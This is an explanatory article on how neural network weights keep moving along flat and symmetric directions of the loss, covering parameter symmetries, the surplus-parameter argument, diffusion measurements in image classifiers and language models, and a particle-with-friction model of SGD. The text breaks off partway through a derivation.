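# How neural network weights move along flat and symmetric directions of the loss

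## How can a network's weights change while its loss stays the same?

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training changes the weights until the function's outputs fit a set of examples. Many weight settings fit equally well, and some give exactly the same function, so a trained network's weights can change, sometimes by a lot, without affecting its performance. Researchers study this freedom partly for practical reasons, such as merging separately trained networks. It also matters to anyone trying to understand how a network works from its weights, because they need to know which features of the weights the task requires and which could just as easily have been different.

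### The vocabulary of training

The loss is a single number that measures how badly a network does on a set of examples. For numerical predictions it is usually the squared difference between the prediction and the correct answer, averaged over the examples. The gradient lists the slope of the loss with respect to each weight, and points in the direction of steepest increase. Gradient descent moves the weights a short distance the opposite way, recomputes the gradient, and repeats. Over a large training set this is slow, so stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates the gradient at each step from a small random sample of examples, a minibatch. One step of SGD changes the weights, written together as θ, by

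Δθ = −(η/B) Σ ∇ℓ(θ, x)

where the sum runs over the B examples x in the minibatch, ∇ℓ(θ, x) is the gradient of the loss on one example, and the learning rate η sets the size of the step. The difference between the minibatch gradient and the gradient over the full training set is the gradient noise, which varies at random from step to step.

In practice, training usually includes momentum and weight decay. Momentum replaces the current gradient with a running average of recent ones, so the weights keep moving for a while in their previous direction. Weight decay shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step. Under plain SGD, this is equivalent to penalizing the sum of the squared weights in the loss.

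The gradient of the loss describes its slope, and the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, describes its curvature. Each eigenvector of the Hessian is a direction in weight space, and its eigenvalue is the curvature in that direction. Where the gradient is zero, moving a distance s along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ changes the loss by about ½λs². A flat direction is one along which the loss changes negligibly or not at all.

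### Two weights and a curve of equal loss

The smallest useful example is a network with two weights, u and w, that turns an input x into the prediction uwx. Ziyin, Li and Ueda (2023) used it in *Noise Balance and Stationary Distribution of Stochastic Gradient Descent* to compare kinds of training noise. Their loss is (uwx − y)², where y is the correct answer. Only the product of the weights affects the prediction. If the best product is 1, then every point on the curve uw = 1, such as (1, 1), (2, ½) or (10, 0.1), makes the same predictions and so has the same loss. Weight decay would add a penalty proportional to u² + w², which varies along the curve and is smallest where the two weights are equal in size. Statements about equal loss refer to the loss without that penalty.

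The Hessian also shows this flatness locally. For inputs whose squares average 1, its eigenvalues at any point on the best curve are 0 and 2(u² + w²). The zero eigenvalue corresponds to the direction (u, −w), which runs along the curve. The other measures the loss's curvature across the curve, and it varies from point to point. It is 4 at (1, 1) but about 200 at (10, 0.1). Two settings with identical behaviour can therefore differ fifty-fold in curvature, so the curvature at a minimum depends partly on which weights represent the function. Full-sized networks have the same property. Deng, Shen and Xiong (2026) note in *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* that rescaling a minimum can make its non-zero Hessian eigenvalues arbitrarily large while the function stays the same.

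The flat direction also changes from point to point. A straight step from (1, 1) to (1.1, 0.9) follows the flat direction at (1, 1) exactly, yet the product falls to 0.99 and the loss rises slightly, so the weights have to keep changing direction to stay on the curve. The gradient has no component along the curve, because at every point of the plane it is a multiple of (w, u), which is perpendicular to (u, −w). Noiseless training in infinitesimal steps therefore keeps u² − w² constant. According to *On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow* (2026), this conserved quantity determines which minimum training reaches.

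### Symmetry, surplus parameters and near-flatness

The curve in the two-weight model comes from a parameter symmetry, a transformation of the weights that leaves the network's function unchanged on every input. Multiplying u by a positive λ and dividing w by λ leaves their product unchanged. A weight setting's symmetry orbit is the set of all settings that parameter symmetries can turn it into. The loss is the same everywhere on an orbit because it depends on the weights only through the function, so more training data cannot remove this flatness.

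A shortage of data can also create flat directions, including some that change the function. If we add a third weight v to the model, so that it predicts uwx + v, and train it on the single example x = 1, y = 1, zero loss requires uw + v = 1. This is one equation in three unknowns, so the solutions form a surface. One direction on the surface is the earlier rescaling, which leaves the function unchanged. Another lowers uw and raises v by the same amount, which changes the predictions at other inputs. With uw = 1 and v = 0, the model predicts 2 at x = 2, but with uw = ½ and v = ½, it predicts 1.5. A second training example at x = 2 would determine both uw and v, leaving only the rescaling free.

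Fitting each training example exactly imposes one equation on the weights, and N equations in K weights leave at least K − N directions free. Jacobsen, Jakobsen and colleagues (2026) make this argument in *Don't Stop Me Yet* and add that the resulting solutions fit the same training data but can make different predictions elsewhere. Cooper (2018), in *The loss landscape of overparameterized neural networks*, proved a precise version for networks with one output and a smooth activation function, the fixed nonlinear function that each neuron applies to the weighted sum of its inputs. If any weight setting reaches zero loss, then, possibly after an arbitrarily small change to the data, the set of all such settings is a smooth surface of dimension K − N. At an ordinary point of the surface, the Hessian has N positive eigenvalues and K − N zeros. A network with several outputs has one equation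 per output per example, so the surface has fewer dimensions. To guarantee that zero loss is possible, Cooper assumed that the last hidden layer is at least as wide as the number of examples. This demanding condition is sufficient but not necessary.

The solution manifold is the set of weight settings with the lowest training loss. In the three-weight example, it is a surface, and each symmetry orbit is only a curve within it.

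*Discovering Symmetries in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and colleagues, 2026) gives an explicit method for moving through such a manifold. It applies to a network with one hidden layer and more hidden neurons than there are examples in a batch. The method reserves as many neurons as there are examples, changes the incoming and outgoing weights of all the other neurons freely, and then solves for the outgoing weights of the reserved neurons that restore the original outputs on the batch. A solution exists whenever the reserved neurons' responses to the examples are linearly independent. With 5 inputs, 100 hidden neurons, 1 output and 10 examples, the method gives a 540-dimensional family within the 600-dimensional weight space, fewer than the 590 dimensions expected from subtracting one constraint per example. The network's outputs can still change on inputs outside the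 batch.

It is less clear whether surplus weights explain anything about today's language models. Cooper wrote in 2018 that networks commonly had orders of magnitude more weights than training examples. *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier* (2026) covers 257 base models (language models before fine-tuning), which typically have far more training tokens than weights. The median dense model, one that uses all its weights on every token, trained on about 6,800 tokens per weight among models with fewer than a billion weights, 1,040 among those with one to ten billion, and 210 among those with ten to a hundred billion. Each token is something to predict, so the number of equations N exceeds the number of weights K, and counting them no longer guarantees flat directions. Such directions may still exist, since many of the equations could be redundant or nearly so, but researchers would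 have to measure them.

Most directions measured in trained networks are nearly flat. In *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning*, Arjevani (2026) describes a recurring pattern in which most eigenvalues sit near zero and a few are isolated outliers. Arjevani's explanation is that the network lies close to a more symmetric configuration whose Hessian has many eigenvalues of exactly zero, and that moving away from this configuration spreads those zeros into a narrow cluster. *Why SGD is not Brownian Motion* (2026) reports the same pattern beyond image classifiers, in a simplified GPT-style language model trained on Shakespeare. The model's largest eigenvalue is about 217, and most of the rest are near zero. By the ½λs² rule, a step of length 0.1 along the steepest direction would raise the loss by about 1.1, while the same step along a direction with eigenvalue 0.001 would raise it by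 0.000005.

Near-flat directions can extend a long way. Rowan and Murphy-Blanchard (2026), in *Visualizing the Loss Landscapes of Physics-Informed Neural Networks*, trained small networks to satisfy a differential equation, then moved the weights away from the solution in steps. At each step they computed the Hessian, picked the eigenvector with the eigenvalue closest to zero, and moved the weights one unit along it. After 500 steps the loss had changed by less than 10⁻⁹, although the weight vector, whose initial length was about 8, had ended about 20 units from where it started. Rescaling can't explain this, because the networks used the tanh activation function, which has no continuous rescaling symmetry. Redundancy explains part of the flatness. The 20 neurons of the last hidden layer computed only 11 effectively independent functions under one version of the loss and 13 under the other,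 so several combinations of outgoing weights had no effect on the output. The number of directions that count as exactly flat depends on the numerical tolerance.

A large language model may not sit at a minimum of the loss. *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale* (2026) estimates the Hessian's eigenvalues for OpenAI's open-weight model with 120 billion parameters. Some are large and negative, so directions of steep descent remain. Because the estimate used a standard Wikipedia text set and OpenAI has not disclosed the training data, it is only weak evidence about the training loss. Still, the solution manifold is an idealisation for such models, although researchers can measure their flat directions.

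### The exact symmetries

Exact symmetries follow from a network's architecture, so one can list them without training the network. The table draws on *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, a survey by Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025). In the table, W₁ and W₂ are the weight matrices before and after a hidden layer of d neurons. Neuron i has incoming weights wᵢ, outgoing weights aᵢ and a bias bᵢ, which is a constant that it adds to its weighted sum.

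| Symmetry | Where it occurs | Change that preserves the function | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reordering neurons | Any layer whose neurons share one activation function | W₁ → PW₁, b → Pb, W₂ → W₂P⁻¹, with P a permutation matrix | Discrete, d! orderings |
| Sign flip | Odd activation functions such as tanh | wᵢ → −wᵢ, bᵢ → −bᵢ, aᵢ → −aᵢ | Discrete, 2ᵈ combinations |
| Reciprocal rescaling | ReLU neurons | wᵢ → λwᵢ, bᵢ → λbᵢ, aᵢ → aᵢ/λ, with λ > 0 | Continuous, 1 dimension per neuron |
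| Scaling before normalisation | Weights that feed a batch-normalisation layer | wᵢ → λwᵢ, with λ > 0 | Continuous, 1 dimension per neuron |
| Query–key matrices | Attention heads | W_Q → MW_Q, W_K → (Mᵀ)⁻¹W_K, with M invertible | Continuous, D² dimensions per head |
| Value–output matrices | Attention heads | W_V → MW_V, W_O → W_OM⁻¹, with M invertible | Continuous, D² dimensions per head |

Reordering neurons leaves the output unchanged because the next layer adds up its inputs, and the order of addition doesn't matter. A sign flip also leaves it unchanged because tanh(−z) = −tanh(z), so the two minus signs cancel. The ReLU function, max(0, z), doubles when z doubles, so halving the outgoing weights restores the original signal. Each ReLU neuron therefore has the same rescaling symmetry as the two-weight model.

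Batch normalisation subtracts the mean of a neuron's summed input over the minibatch and divides by its standard deviation. Doubling the incoming weights doubles both the numerator and the denominator, so the result stays the same without any other weight having to change. In practice the symmetry is very slightly inexact, because implementations add a small constant to the denominator.

In a transformer, the architecture behind current language models, an attention head determines how much each token draws on each other token. It multiplies one token's vector x by a query matrix W_Q and another's, x′, by a key matrix W_K, then takes the inner product (W_Qx)ᵀ(W_Kx′) as a score. The scores depend only on the product W_QᵀW_K, so replacing W_Q with MᵀW_Q and W_K with M⁻¹W_K leaves them unchanged for any invertible matrix M. In *Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism*,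 Morrow (2026) points out that when every vector has a single component, W_Q and W_K are single numbers and only their product has any effect. Morrow also shows that the bias some implementations add to the keys never affects the output, because it shifts all the scores for a given query equally, and the softmax function that turns scores into proportions gives the same result after a common shift.

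Reordering and sign flips are discrete. They move the weights to a separate, equivalent setting in weight space and cannot be made gradually, although low-loss paths between reordered copies can exist. Rescalings and transformations by invertible matrices are continuous. They can be arbitrarily small, and varying them traces out a curve or surface of constant loss through the starting point. The two-weight model has both kinds of symmetry. Its curve uw = 1 has one branch where both weights are positive and another where both are negative. Rescaling moves the weights along a branch, while flipping both signs moves them to the other branch.

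Deng and colleagues proved that, in ReLU networks with hidden layers at least two neurons wide, reordering and positive rescaling account for every sufficiently smooth transformation that preserves the function at all weight settings. Particular settings can have extra freedom that does not extend to a transformation of the whole weight space. For example, if a neuron never activates on any input, small changes to its weights have no effect on the function. In *Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks*, Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick (2023) found that, in randomly initialised networks, such cases become more likely as depth grows and less likely as width grows. For most other architectures, it is still unknown whether the list of known symmetries is complete, as Zhao and colleagues acknowledge in their work on discovering symmetries.

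### Counting them

A ReLU network with 2 inputs, 3 hidden neurons and 1 output has 13 parameters: 6 incoming weights, 3 hidden biases, 3 outgoing weights and an output bias. Rescaling the hidden neurons gives 3 dimensions along which the function stays the same, and reordering them gives 3! = 6 copies, so a typical function corresponds to six separate three-dimensional sheets in the 13-dimensional parameter space. The number of orderings grows much faster with width than the number of rescaling dimensions. A hidden layer of 128 neurons has 128 rescaling dimensions but 128! orderings, which Deng and colleagues put at about 3.86 × 10²¹⁵. As networks widen, rescaling dimensions become a smaller share of all parameters. In a deep network of constant width W, that share is roughly 1/(W + 1), or about 0.1% at width 1,000.

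Attention weights can move continuously in many more directions without changing the loss. Consider a layer that represents each token by 768 numbers and has 12 heads of dimension D = 64. Each head has four matrices of 64 × 768 entries, or 196,608 weights. The query–key pair can be transformed by any invertible 64 × 64 matrix, which gives it 64² = 4,096 free dimensions. The value–output pair has another 4,096, so one twenty-fourth of the head's dimensions are free. This matches Morrow's general formula, in which the free share of attention weights is one over twice the number of heads. Reordering the 64 coordinates inside a query–key pair adds nothing to the count, because a permutation matrix is invertible. The invertible matrices form two disconnected sets, one with positive determinant and one with negative, so the orbit of a single head has 2 × 2 = 4 separate pieces. The 12 heads can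 also be reordered in 12! ways, about 479 million.

Most current language models have less freedom than this, because they use rotary position encoding, which rotates the queries and keys by angles that depend on each token's position. The rotation sits between the two matrices, so M cancels only if it commutes with every such rotation. Tran, Bui and colleagues (2026) showed in *Functional Equivalence in Attention* that each pair of coordinates can still be rotated and rescaled independently. In the example, the 32 pairs have two free dimensions each, so the query–key freedom drops from 4,096 dimensions to 64. The value–output freedom is unchanged, so the free share of the head falls from about 4.2% to 2.1%.

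### Random movement and directed movement

Weights can move along a flat direction by diffusion or by directed motion. Diffusion is random movement with no preferred direction, like that of a pollen grain in water. Directed motion has a preferred direction, even if it is slow and jittery.

The usual way to tell them apart is the mean squared displacement, the average squared distance between the weights now and the weights a given number of steps earlier. Over n steps, it grows as a²n in an ordinary random walk with independent steps of length a, and as v²n² at a constant velocity v. With steps of length 0.01, ten thousand steps carry the weights a typical distance of 1 by pure diffusion and 100 in a straight line. Growth as any power of time other than one is called anomalous diffusion. The 500 unit steps in Rowan and Murphy-Blanchard's walk ended about 20 units out, close to the √500 ≈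 22 of a random walk. This is perhaps unsurprising, since with so many eigenvalues near zero, the choice of eigenvector at each step was close to arbitrary.

Short measurements can miss a steady drift in the weights. Suppose each random step of 0.01 also carries a consistent push of 0.0001. The push is a hundred times smaller than the random step and barely detectable at first. But its contribution to the squared displacement grows with the square of time, while that of diffusion grows only in proportion to time. The two contributions are equal after ten thousand steps, and the push contributes more from then on.

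Many papers would call the push "drift", a word that has opposite meanings in two fields these studies borrow from. In stochastic calculus, the mathematics of randomly moving quantities, drift is the systematic part of the movement. Ziyin and colleagues approximate SGD by the equation

dθ = −∇L dt + √(T·C) dW

in which L is the loss over the whole training set, C describes the size and shape of the gradient noise, T is the learning rate divided by the minibatch size, and dW is a random increment. A mathematician would call the first term the drift and the second the diffusion. In biology, genetic drift is the random change in how common gene variants are, caused by chance in which individuals happen to reproduce. It has no preferred direction, so a biologist's drift is closer to a mathematician's diffusion.

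The two-weight model shows that flatness alone does not determine how the weights move. Ziyin and colleagues ran it in three ways, keeping the loss function the same and changing only the noise. Gradient descent without noise kept u² − w² at its starting value. When they added artificial noise of equal strength in every direction, the weights diffused along the valley without limit. Under SGD, where the noise came from the random choice of examples, the weights moved steadily towards the point where u² = w².

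## Do the weights keep moving after the loss levels off?

The weights of image classifiers generally keep moving after the loss levels off. Since 2016, several groups have kept training networks after the loss stopped visibly improving and found that the weights continued to move. How far they move depends heavily on the learning rate, and some of the late movement is slow further learning. There are only a few measurements for language models, mostly from 2025 and 2026.

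### Early measurements on image classifiers

Lipton (2016), in *Stuck in a What?*, trained five copies of a convolutional network with 819,557 weights on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Each copy started from different random weights and ran for 200 epochs, or passes through the training data. All five reached zero error by epoch 100, but their weights kept moving. Lipton concluded that they were crossing a large flat basin rather than sitting at a point where the gradient is zero.

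This evidence is weaker than it sounds because the loss can keep falling after the network reaches zero error, meaning that it classifies every image correctly. Training also used weight decay, which shrinks the weights, and dropout, which switches off random neurons at each step. Both could also have moved the weights. Lipton found that two directions explained 81% of the variance along a training path, and that ten explained 96%. A long random walk in many dimensions gives similar figures, about 76% and 94%, so these percentages don't establish that the weights followed an orderly route.

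Hoffer, Hubara and Soudry (2017), in *Train longer, generalize better*, found that the distance between image classifiers' weights and their initial values grew with the logarithm of the number of steps. Going from 1,000 to 10,000 steps therefore adds as much distance as going from 10,000 to 100,000, whereas a random walk's distance would roughly triple with each tenfold increase. They compared the weights to a particle on a rugged landscape, where moving farther means crossing higher barriers and the time needed to cross a barrier grows exponentially with its height. However, their measurements come from the initial phase of training at a high learning rate, so they are weak evidence about what happens after the loss levels off.

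Baity-Jesi and colleagues (2018), in *Comparing Dynamics*, did follow networks to that point, to see whether training resembles the behaviour of a glass, a disordered material whose particles rearrange more and more slowly as it ages. They trained four architectures, with about 60,000 to 300 million weights, at a constant learning rate and without regularisation. In each run they measured the mean squared displacement of the weights from many starting times.

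While the loss was falling, the networks aged like a glass. The longer a network had trained, the longer its weights took to move a given distance. Once the loss was close to zero, the only further slowing came from weakening gradient noise. When Baity-Jesi and colleagues divided each displacement curve by the strength of the noise at its starting time, curves from different starting times coincided, as they would for diffusion along the bottom of the landscape. In a control network with 10 hidden neurons instead of 10,000, the loss stayed well above zero and the weights behaved like a glass throughout. The pattern was less clear in larger networks. The 18-layer residual network (a network with shortcut connections between layers) did not train long enough to fully reach the final stage, and in deeper ones the curves coincided less well.

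In *Anomalous diffusion dynamics of learning in deep neural networks*, Chen, Qu and Gong (2021) measured how the type of diffusion changes during training. Their main example was a 14-layer residual network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, for 500 epochs, or about 24,000 steps. They computed the mean squared displacement of the weights within windows of 1,000 steps. In early windows, the displacement grew faster than in ordinary diffusion, except over the shortest intervals. From about step 21,000, it grew as the number of steps to the power 0.78, so doubling the number of steps multiplied it by about 1.7, compared with 2 in ordinary diffusion. The weights were still moving in this slower way when they extended training to 5,000 epochs.

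The single exponent does not capture how the movement varies with interval length. Even in the late phase, the curve rose more steeply than ordinary diffusion over intervals longer than 532 steps. Measuring only short intervals would make the weights appear to be slowing down and miss signs of some persistent movement.

### Five finished networks, trained further

The most direct test is to keep training networks that other people have finished training. Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2021) did this in *The Limiting Dynamics of SGD* with five standard image classifiers already trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs. Two were residual networks, ResNet-18 and ResNet-34. The other three were VGG networks, an older convolutional design without shortcut connections. VGG-11 and one VGG-16 had batch normalisation, and the other VGG-16 had no normalisation layers.

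Kunin and colleagues trained each network for ten more epochs, about 50,000 steps, with the settings from the end of its original training. They used minibatches of 256 images, a momentum coefficient of 0.9, and weight decay. The learning rate was 10⁻⁴ for the residual networks and 10⁻⁵ for the VGG networks. Every 250 steps, they recorded the length of the latest step and the total displacement from the weights at the start of this extra training.

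The squared step length stayed nearly constant in all five networks, so the weights kept moving. Their squared displacement from the starting point kept growing, roughly as a power of the number of steps. Earlier studies had reported steady step sizes only for weights that feed a normalisation layer, where the scaling symmetry might have explained them. Kunin and colleagues found the same behaviour when they included all the weights, and in the network without normalisation.

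When they fitted the power law to longer stretches of ResNet-18's path, the exponent rose, though by less and less. They suggest that the displacement may be a sum of several power laws, with the fastest-growing one dominating at long times. Chen and colleagues' late curves also steepened over longer intervals. A weak systematic push beneath larger random steps would produce this pattern, but a rising exponent does not prove that there is one.

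### Has the loss really stopped falling?

A loss curve can look flat while the network is still descending. Most classifiers minimise the cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class, which approaches zero but never reaches it. In a two-class problem, if the network scores the correct class 5 points above the other, the loss is about 0.0067. Doubling the output weights doubles the lead to 10 and reduces the loss to about 0.000045, a change too small to see on most plots. Three of the four networks that Baity-Jesi and colleagues studied used cross-entropy, and the loss was still falling slowly in the final stage. Some of the movement they measured may therefore have been ordinary descent.

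The loss can also level off at a high learning rate while the weights are still making progress. Large steps make the weights bounce across the steep directions, which keeps the loss high even as they improve along other directions. Hoffer and colleagues found that training longer at the initial high rate, after the validation error had stopped improving, led to better accuracy once they lowered the rate.

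Kerr Winter and Janssen (2024), in *Glassy dynamics in deep neural networks*, avoided the problem by using a loss that can reach exactly zero. They trained networks with up to 34,522 weights to tell odd digits from even ones, using a squared hinge loss, which is zero for any example that the network gets right by a sufficient margin. When they continued training with artificial random noise of equal strength in every direction, the weights of networks large enough to fit all the data diffused normally. Without noise, the mean squared displacement after 100,000 steps was about 10⁻¹⁶, below the rounding error of the computation, so the weights need noise to keep moving in a region that is flat in every direction.

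Ordinary gradient noise disappears in a region where every example has zero loss. Because the loss cannot be negative, the gradient on each example is zero there, so every minibatch gradient is also zero and plain SGD stops. The weights keep moving only if something still produces gradients, such as examples the network cannot fit exactly, dropout or weight decay. The networks in the ImageNet experiment were trained with cross-entropy and did not fit their data perfectly, so they still had gradient noise.

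Penalising large weights can also limit how far they move. When Kerr Winter and Janssen added such a penalty and trained with SGD, the mean squared displacement levelled off at about 10⁻⁴ per weight, which corresponds to a typical movement of 0.01. They attribute this limit to the penalty, which makes flat directions slope towards the origin.

### What learning-rate decay does

Most training runs reduce the learning rate towards the end, often to nearly zero. A tenfold cut makes each step about ten times shorter, so directed motion needs ten times as many steps to cover the same distance, and diffusion needs a hundred times as many. If the rate falls linearly to zero and the steps are independent, with lengths proportional to the rate, the last tenth of training contributes only a thousandth of the total squared displacement. When a network's weights barely move at the end of such a schedule,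 the small steps may be the only reason, so the lack of movement is not evidence that the network has reached a special point on the solution manifold.

The learning rate doesn't have to be large to keep the weights moving. The residual networks in the ImageNet experiment kept moving at a learning rate of 10⁻⁴, a thousandth of the rate Chen and colleagues mainly used. But a low learning rate also delays the descent. Chen and colleagues found that at rates below 0.05, their network did not reach the slow-diffusion phase within 500 epochs. At 0.001, its squared displacement grew as the square of the number of steps for at least the first 5,000 steps, as it would in steady motion along a straight line. A high exponent for this growth may therefore mean only that the network has not finished learning.

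*The Directionality of Optimization Trajectories in Neural Networks* (Singh, He and colleagues, 2025) follows a 50-layer residual network through 90 epochs of training on ImageNet, with tenfold cuts in the learning rate at epochs 30 and 60. By about epoch 30, the direction of the weight vector from the origin had almost stopped changing, but the weights kept moving. In the later epochs they moved much less per epoch, and each epoch usually undid part of the previous epoch's movement. For a short time around the cuts, successive epochs instead moved the weights in broadly similar directions. Singh and colleagues think the lower learning rate only partly explains why the late movements are small.

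A weight can stay fixed because its updates are too small for the number format to record. Shiromani (2026), in *What a Weight Update Buys*, fine-tuned a language model with half a billion weights, storing them only in bf16, a common 16-bit format. In this format, rounding erases any update smaller than half the gap between neighbouring numbers. At a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷, 99% of the weights could never move. At a rate a hundred times higher, between 36% and 46% were still stuck. The usual remedy is to keep a 32-bit copy of the weights and apply the updates to that.

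### Measurements on language models

Few comparable measurements exist for transformers. *Almost Bayesian* (2025) has the closest to the ImageNet experiment, taken on language models that were trained further on their original data after they had converged. It reports that the weights' movement agreed with a theory of slower-than-normal diffusion. The other measurements come from ordinary pretraining, where the loss is usually still falling slowly, so they show that weights move late in training but not whether they move after learning has stopped.

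In *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings*, Kishino, Takase and colleagues (2025) compared checkpoints (saved copies of the weights) of five open language models from the Pythia family, with 410 million to 6.9 billion weights. The checkpoints came from steps 120,000 to 130,000, out of 143,000 training steps. The squared distance between a model's checkpoints grew as a power of the number of steps between them, with an exponent between 0.83 and 1.1, close to the exponent of 1 for ordinary diffusion. For the probabilities that the models assigned to 10,000 texts, the exponent was only 0.15 to 0.33. With exponents of 0.9 and 0.2, ten times as many steps would multiply the squared distance by about 8 for the weights but only 1.6 for the outputs.

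This suggests that behaviour settles long before the weights do, but rapid jitter in the outputs could also explain the low exponent. If the outputs jitter quickly around a slowly changing average, two checkpoints only 1,000 steps apart will already differ noticeably, and the difference will grow little over longer gaps, even if the average keeps changing. The released checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, too far to show how quickly the outputs jitter. Each exponent is also estimated from only about ten distances.

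In Pythia, the learning rate was falling during the measurements. *Representational drift in a code model* (2026) avoids this complication by using checkpoints of OpenCoder, a language model for programming that trained at a constant learning rate. OpenCoder's optimiser, from the Adam family, makes each weight's update roughly the size of the learning rate, whatever the size of the gradient. If successive steps were independent, D steps would move a weight by about the learning rate times √D. Over stretches of 20,000 to 30,000 steps, the weights moved 65% of that distance early in training and 30% late. Successive steps therefore cancelled each other more later in training, even though the learning rate did not change.

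The paper describes this as a walk confined to a shrinking region. That region must have moved, because the weight matrices grew by more than 80% over pretraining. The measurement covers only three matrices in a single layer. The result does not necessarily conflict with the Pythia result, since a walk whose nearby steps partly cancel can still have an exponent of 1 but spread more slowly.

### Which directions did the weights travel in?

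Total displacement does not show whether the weights moved along flat directions. To test this in Olmo-3-7B, an open language model, Shiromani estimated how much a change in the weights affects next-token predictions, relative to a random change of the same size. A ratio of 0 would mean that the change was in a flat direction, and a ratio of 1 would mean that it affected predictions as much as a random change.

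Two long stretches of pretraining moved the weights by more than a third of their length. Their ratios were 0.78 and 0.95, so the net movement was not particularly biased toward flat directions, though random directions are already fairly harmless in a network with so many near-zero Hessian eigenvalues. Preference training teaches a model to favour the responses that people or other models prefer. It moved the weights less than a thousandth as much, but with ratios between 3,304 and 6,165.

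The ratio is calculated as if the weights moved in a straight line, but flat valleys curve, so it is less reliable for a displacement this large. In the two-weight model, the straight line between the equivalent settings (1, 1) and (2, ½) has a ratio of 0.2 instead of 0 when measured with the curvature at (1, 1). A ratio near 1 could therefore include some movement along curved valleys.

Changes in the network's tangent kernel are equally hard to interpret. The kernel is a table of how strongly a small training step on one example would affect the output on another. In *New Evidence of the Two-Phase Learning Dynamics of Neural Networks*, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2025) found that the kernels of two image classifiers kept changing late in training, though only within a narrow range. But a kernel can change even when the weights only move along a symmetry orbit. In the two-weight model, it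 is proportional to u² + w², which changes along the curve uw = 1 while the function stays the same.

Freezing weights is a more direct way to test whether their late movement matters. Partway through training, Singh and colleagues froze everything except the scale and shift parameters of the normalisation layers. When they did this halfway through a 160-epoch run of a 20-layer residual network on CIFAR-10, the final accuracy was within 1% of what full training achieved, although only 0.5% of the parameters could still change. In the 50-layer ImageNet network, freezing the same parameters from epoch 60 lowered accuracy by about 2%. Most of the weights could therefore have stopped moving with little loss of accuracy. This doesn't prove that they had been moving along flat directions, because the normalisation parameters may have made up for improvements the frozen weights could no longer make.

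## Is this movement a random walk along flat directions?

This movement may not be a random walk along flat directions. The distance the weights have travelled can keep growing roughly as a power of time for tens of thousands of steps, even if they never move along an exactly flat direction. Slightly curved directions are enough to produce this growth, because the weights take a very long time to reach the limits of their movement there. Some of the late movement is also directed rather than random.

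### SGD as a particle with mass and friction

The most detailed theory comes from Kunin and colleagues, who developed it to explain their measurements on ImageNet classifiers. In their version of momentum, each step multiplies the weights' velocity by a coefficient β, subtracts the minibatch gradient and a weight-decay term λθ, and then moves the weights by η times the new velocity. Kunin and colleagues approximated these steps by the equation

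(η/2)(1 + β) θ″ + (1 − β) θ′ + λθ = −∇L + random force

where θ′ and θ″ are the velocity and acceleration of the weights, and ∇L is the gradient over the full training set. The same equation describes a particle of mass (η/2)(1 + β) that slides over the loss surface with friction 1 − β while random forces push it around. The random forces are the gradient noise. With a momentum coefficient of 0.9, friction uses up most of each push within about ten steps.

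To solve the equation, Kunin and colleagues assumed that the loss near the end of training is a quadratic bowl and that the covariance matrix of the gradient noise is σ²H, a constant times the Hessian. The noise is then strongest in the directions where the loss curves most sharply. This form of the covariance is only an assumption for deep networks, but it can be derived for linear regression if the prediction errors have variance σ² and are unrelated to the inputs. The gradient for one example is the prediction error times the input vector x, so the covariance of these gradients is σ² times the average of xxᵀ, which is the Hessian.

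Under these assumptions, a steeper direction has both a stronger pull towards the minimum and stronger noise, and the two effects cancel. Without weight decay, the variance of the weights settles at

v = ησ² / (2B(1 − β))

in every direction with positive curvature, where B is the minibatch size. The weights therefore spread out as if they were moving on a different surface, which Kunin and colleagues call the modified loss. It has the same minimum as the original loss but is equally curved in all non-flat directions. Weight decay multiplies the variance by ρ/(ρ + λ), where ρ is the curvature. At a weight decay of 10⁻⁴, this halves the variance in a direction with curvature 10⁻⁴ and makes almost no difference in one with curvature 1.

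However, the weights jitter faster in steep directions than in shallow ones, because the variance of their velocity is proportional to the curvature. In the steepest directions, where ρ + λ exceeds (1 − β)²/(2η(1 + β)), they also oscillate across the minimum. This threshold is about 26 for a learning rate η of 10⁻⁴ and momentum β of 0.9.

*Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (2026) notes in its review of earlier work that uneven noise and flat directions can keep the weights circulating around critical points in this way. Chaudhari and Soatto proposed in 2018 that SGD settles into closed loops. Kunin and colleagues doubt this happens in real networks, because the oscillations in different directions have unrelated frequencies, so the combined path would rarely close.

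### Tests on ResNet-18

Kunin and colleagues tested the theory on a trained ResNet-18. They estimated the 30 steepest Hessian directions, continued training for five epochs, and plotted the weights' path in the plane of the steepest and the thirtieth. The steepest direction had about six times the curvature of the thirtieth, but the path spread about equally far in both. Noise of equal strength in every direction would have spread it about 2.4 (√6) times as far in the thirtieth. The velocities also varied more in the steepest direction, as the theory predicts.

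Plots of position against velocity showed noisy clockwise rotation. This alone is weak evidence of oscillation, because any particle that moves but stays near one place circulates clockwise on such a plot. The two directions also had different dominant frequencies, which is better evidence.

They then varied the training settings one at a time, starting from a learning rate of 10⁻⁴, minibatches of 256 images and momentum of 0.9. The learning rate ranged from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻³, the minibatch size from 32 to 1,024 and the momentum from 0.8 to 0.99, with 20 values of each. Each run lasted two epochs. The theory gives the average squared step length as

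η²σ² tr(H) / (B(1 − β²))

where tr(H) is the sum of the Hessian's eigenvalues. Computing this sum was too expensive, so they estimated σ² tr(H) from one run, and the formula then matched the step lengths in all the others. But this is not a test of the link between noise and curvature. Any gradient noise of constant strength that is independent from step to step would make step lengths depend on η, B and β in the same way.

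The exponent of the squared displacement was harder to explain. Raising the learning rate lowered it, so the weights' long-range movement slowed relative to the size of their steps. Kunin and colleagues attribute this to stronger oscillation, which makes later steps cancel earlier ones. The exponent also varied with minibatch size, first in one direction and then in the other. The theory does not obviously account for this, because minibatch size does not affect whether the weights oscillate.

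### How bounded movement can look like diffusion

The case without momentum shows what the theory says about flat directions. Suppose that the weights have already reached the steady state. In a direction with curvature ρ, their position k steps later has a covariance with their present position of v·exp(−ηρk), so the mean squared displacement is

2v(1 − exp(−ηρk))

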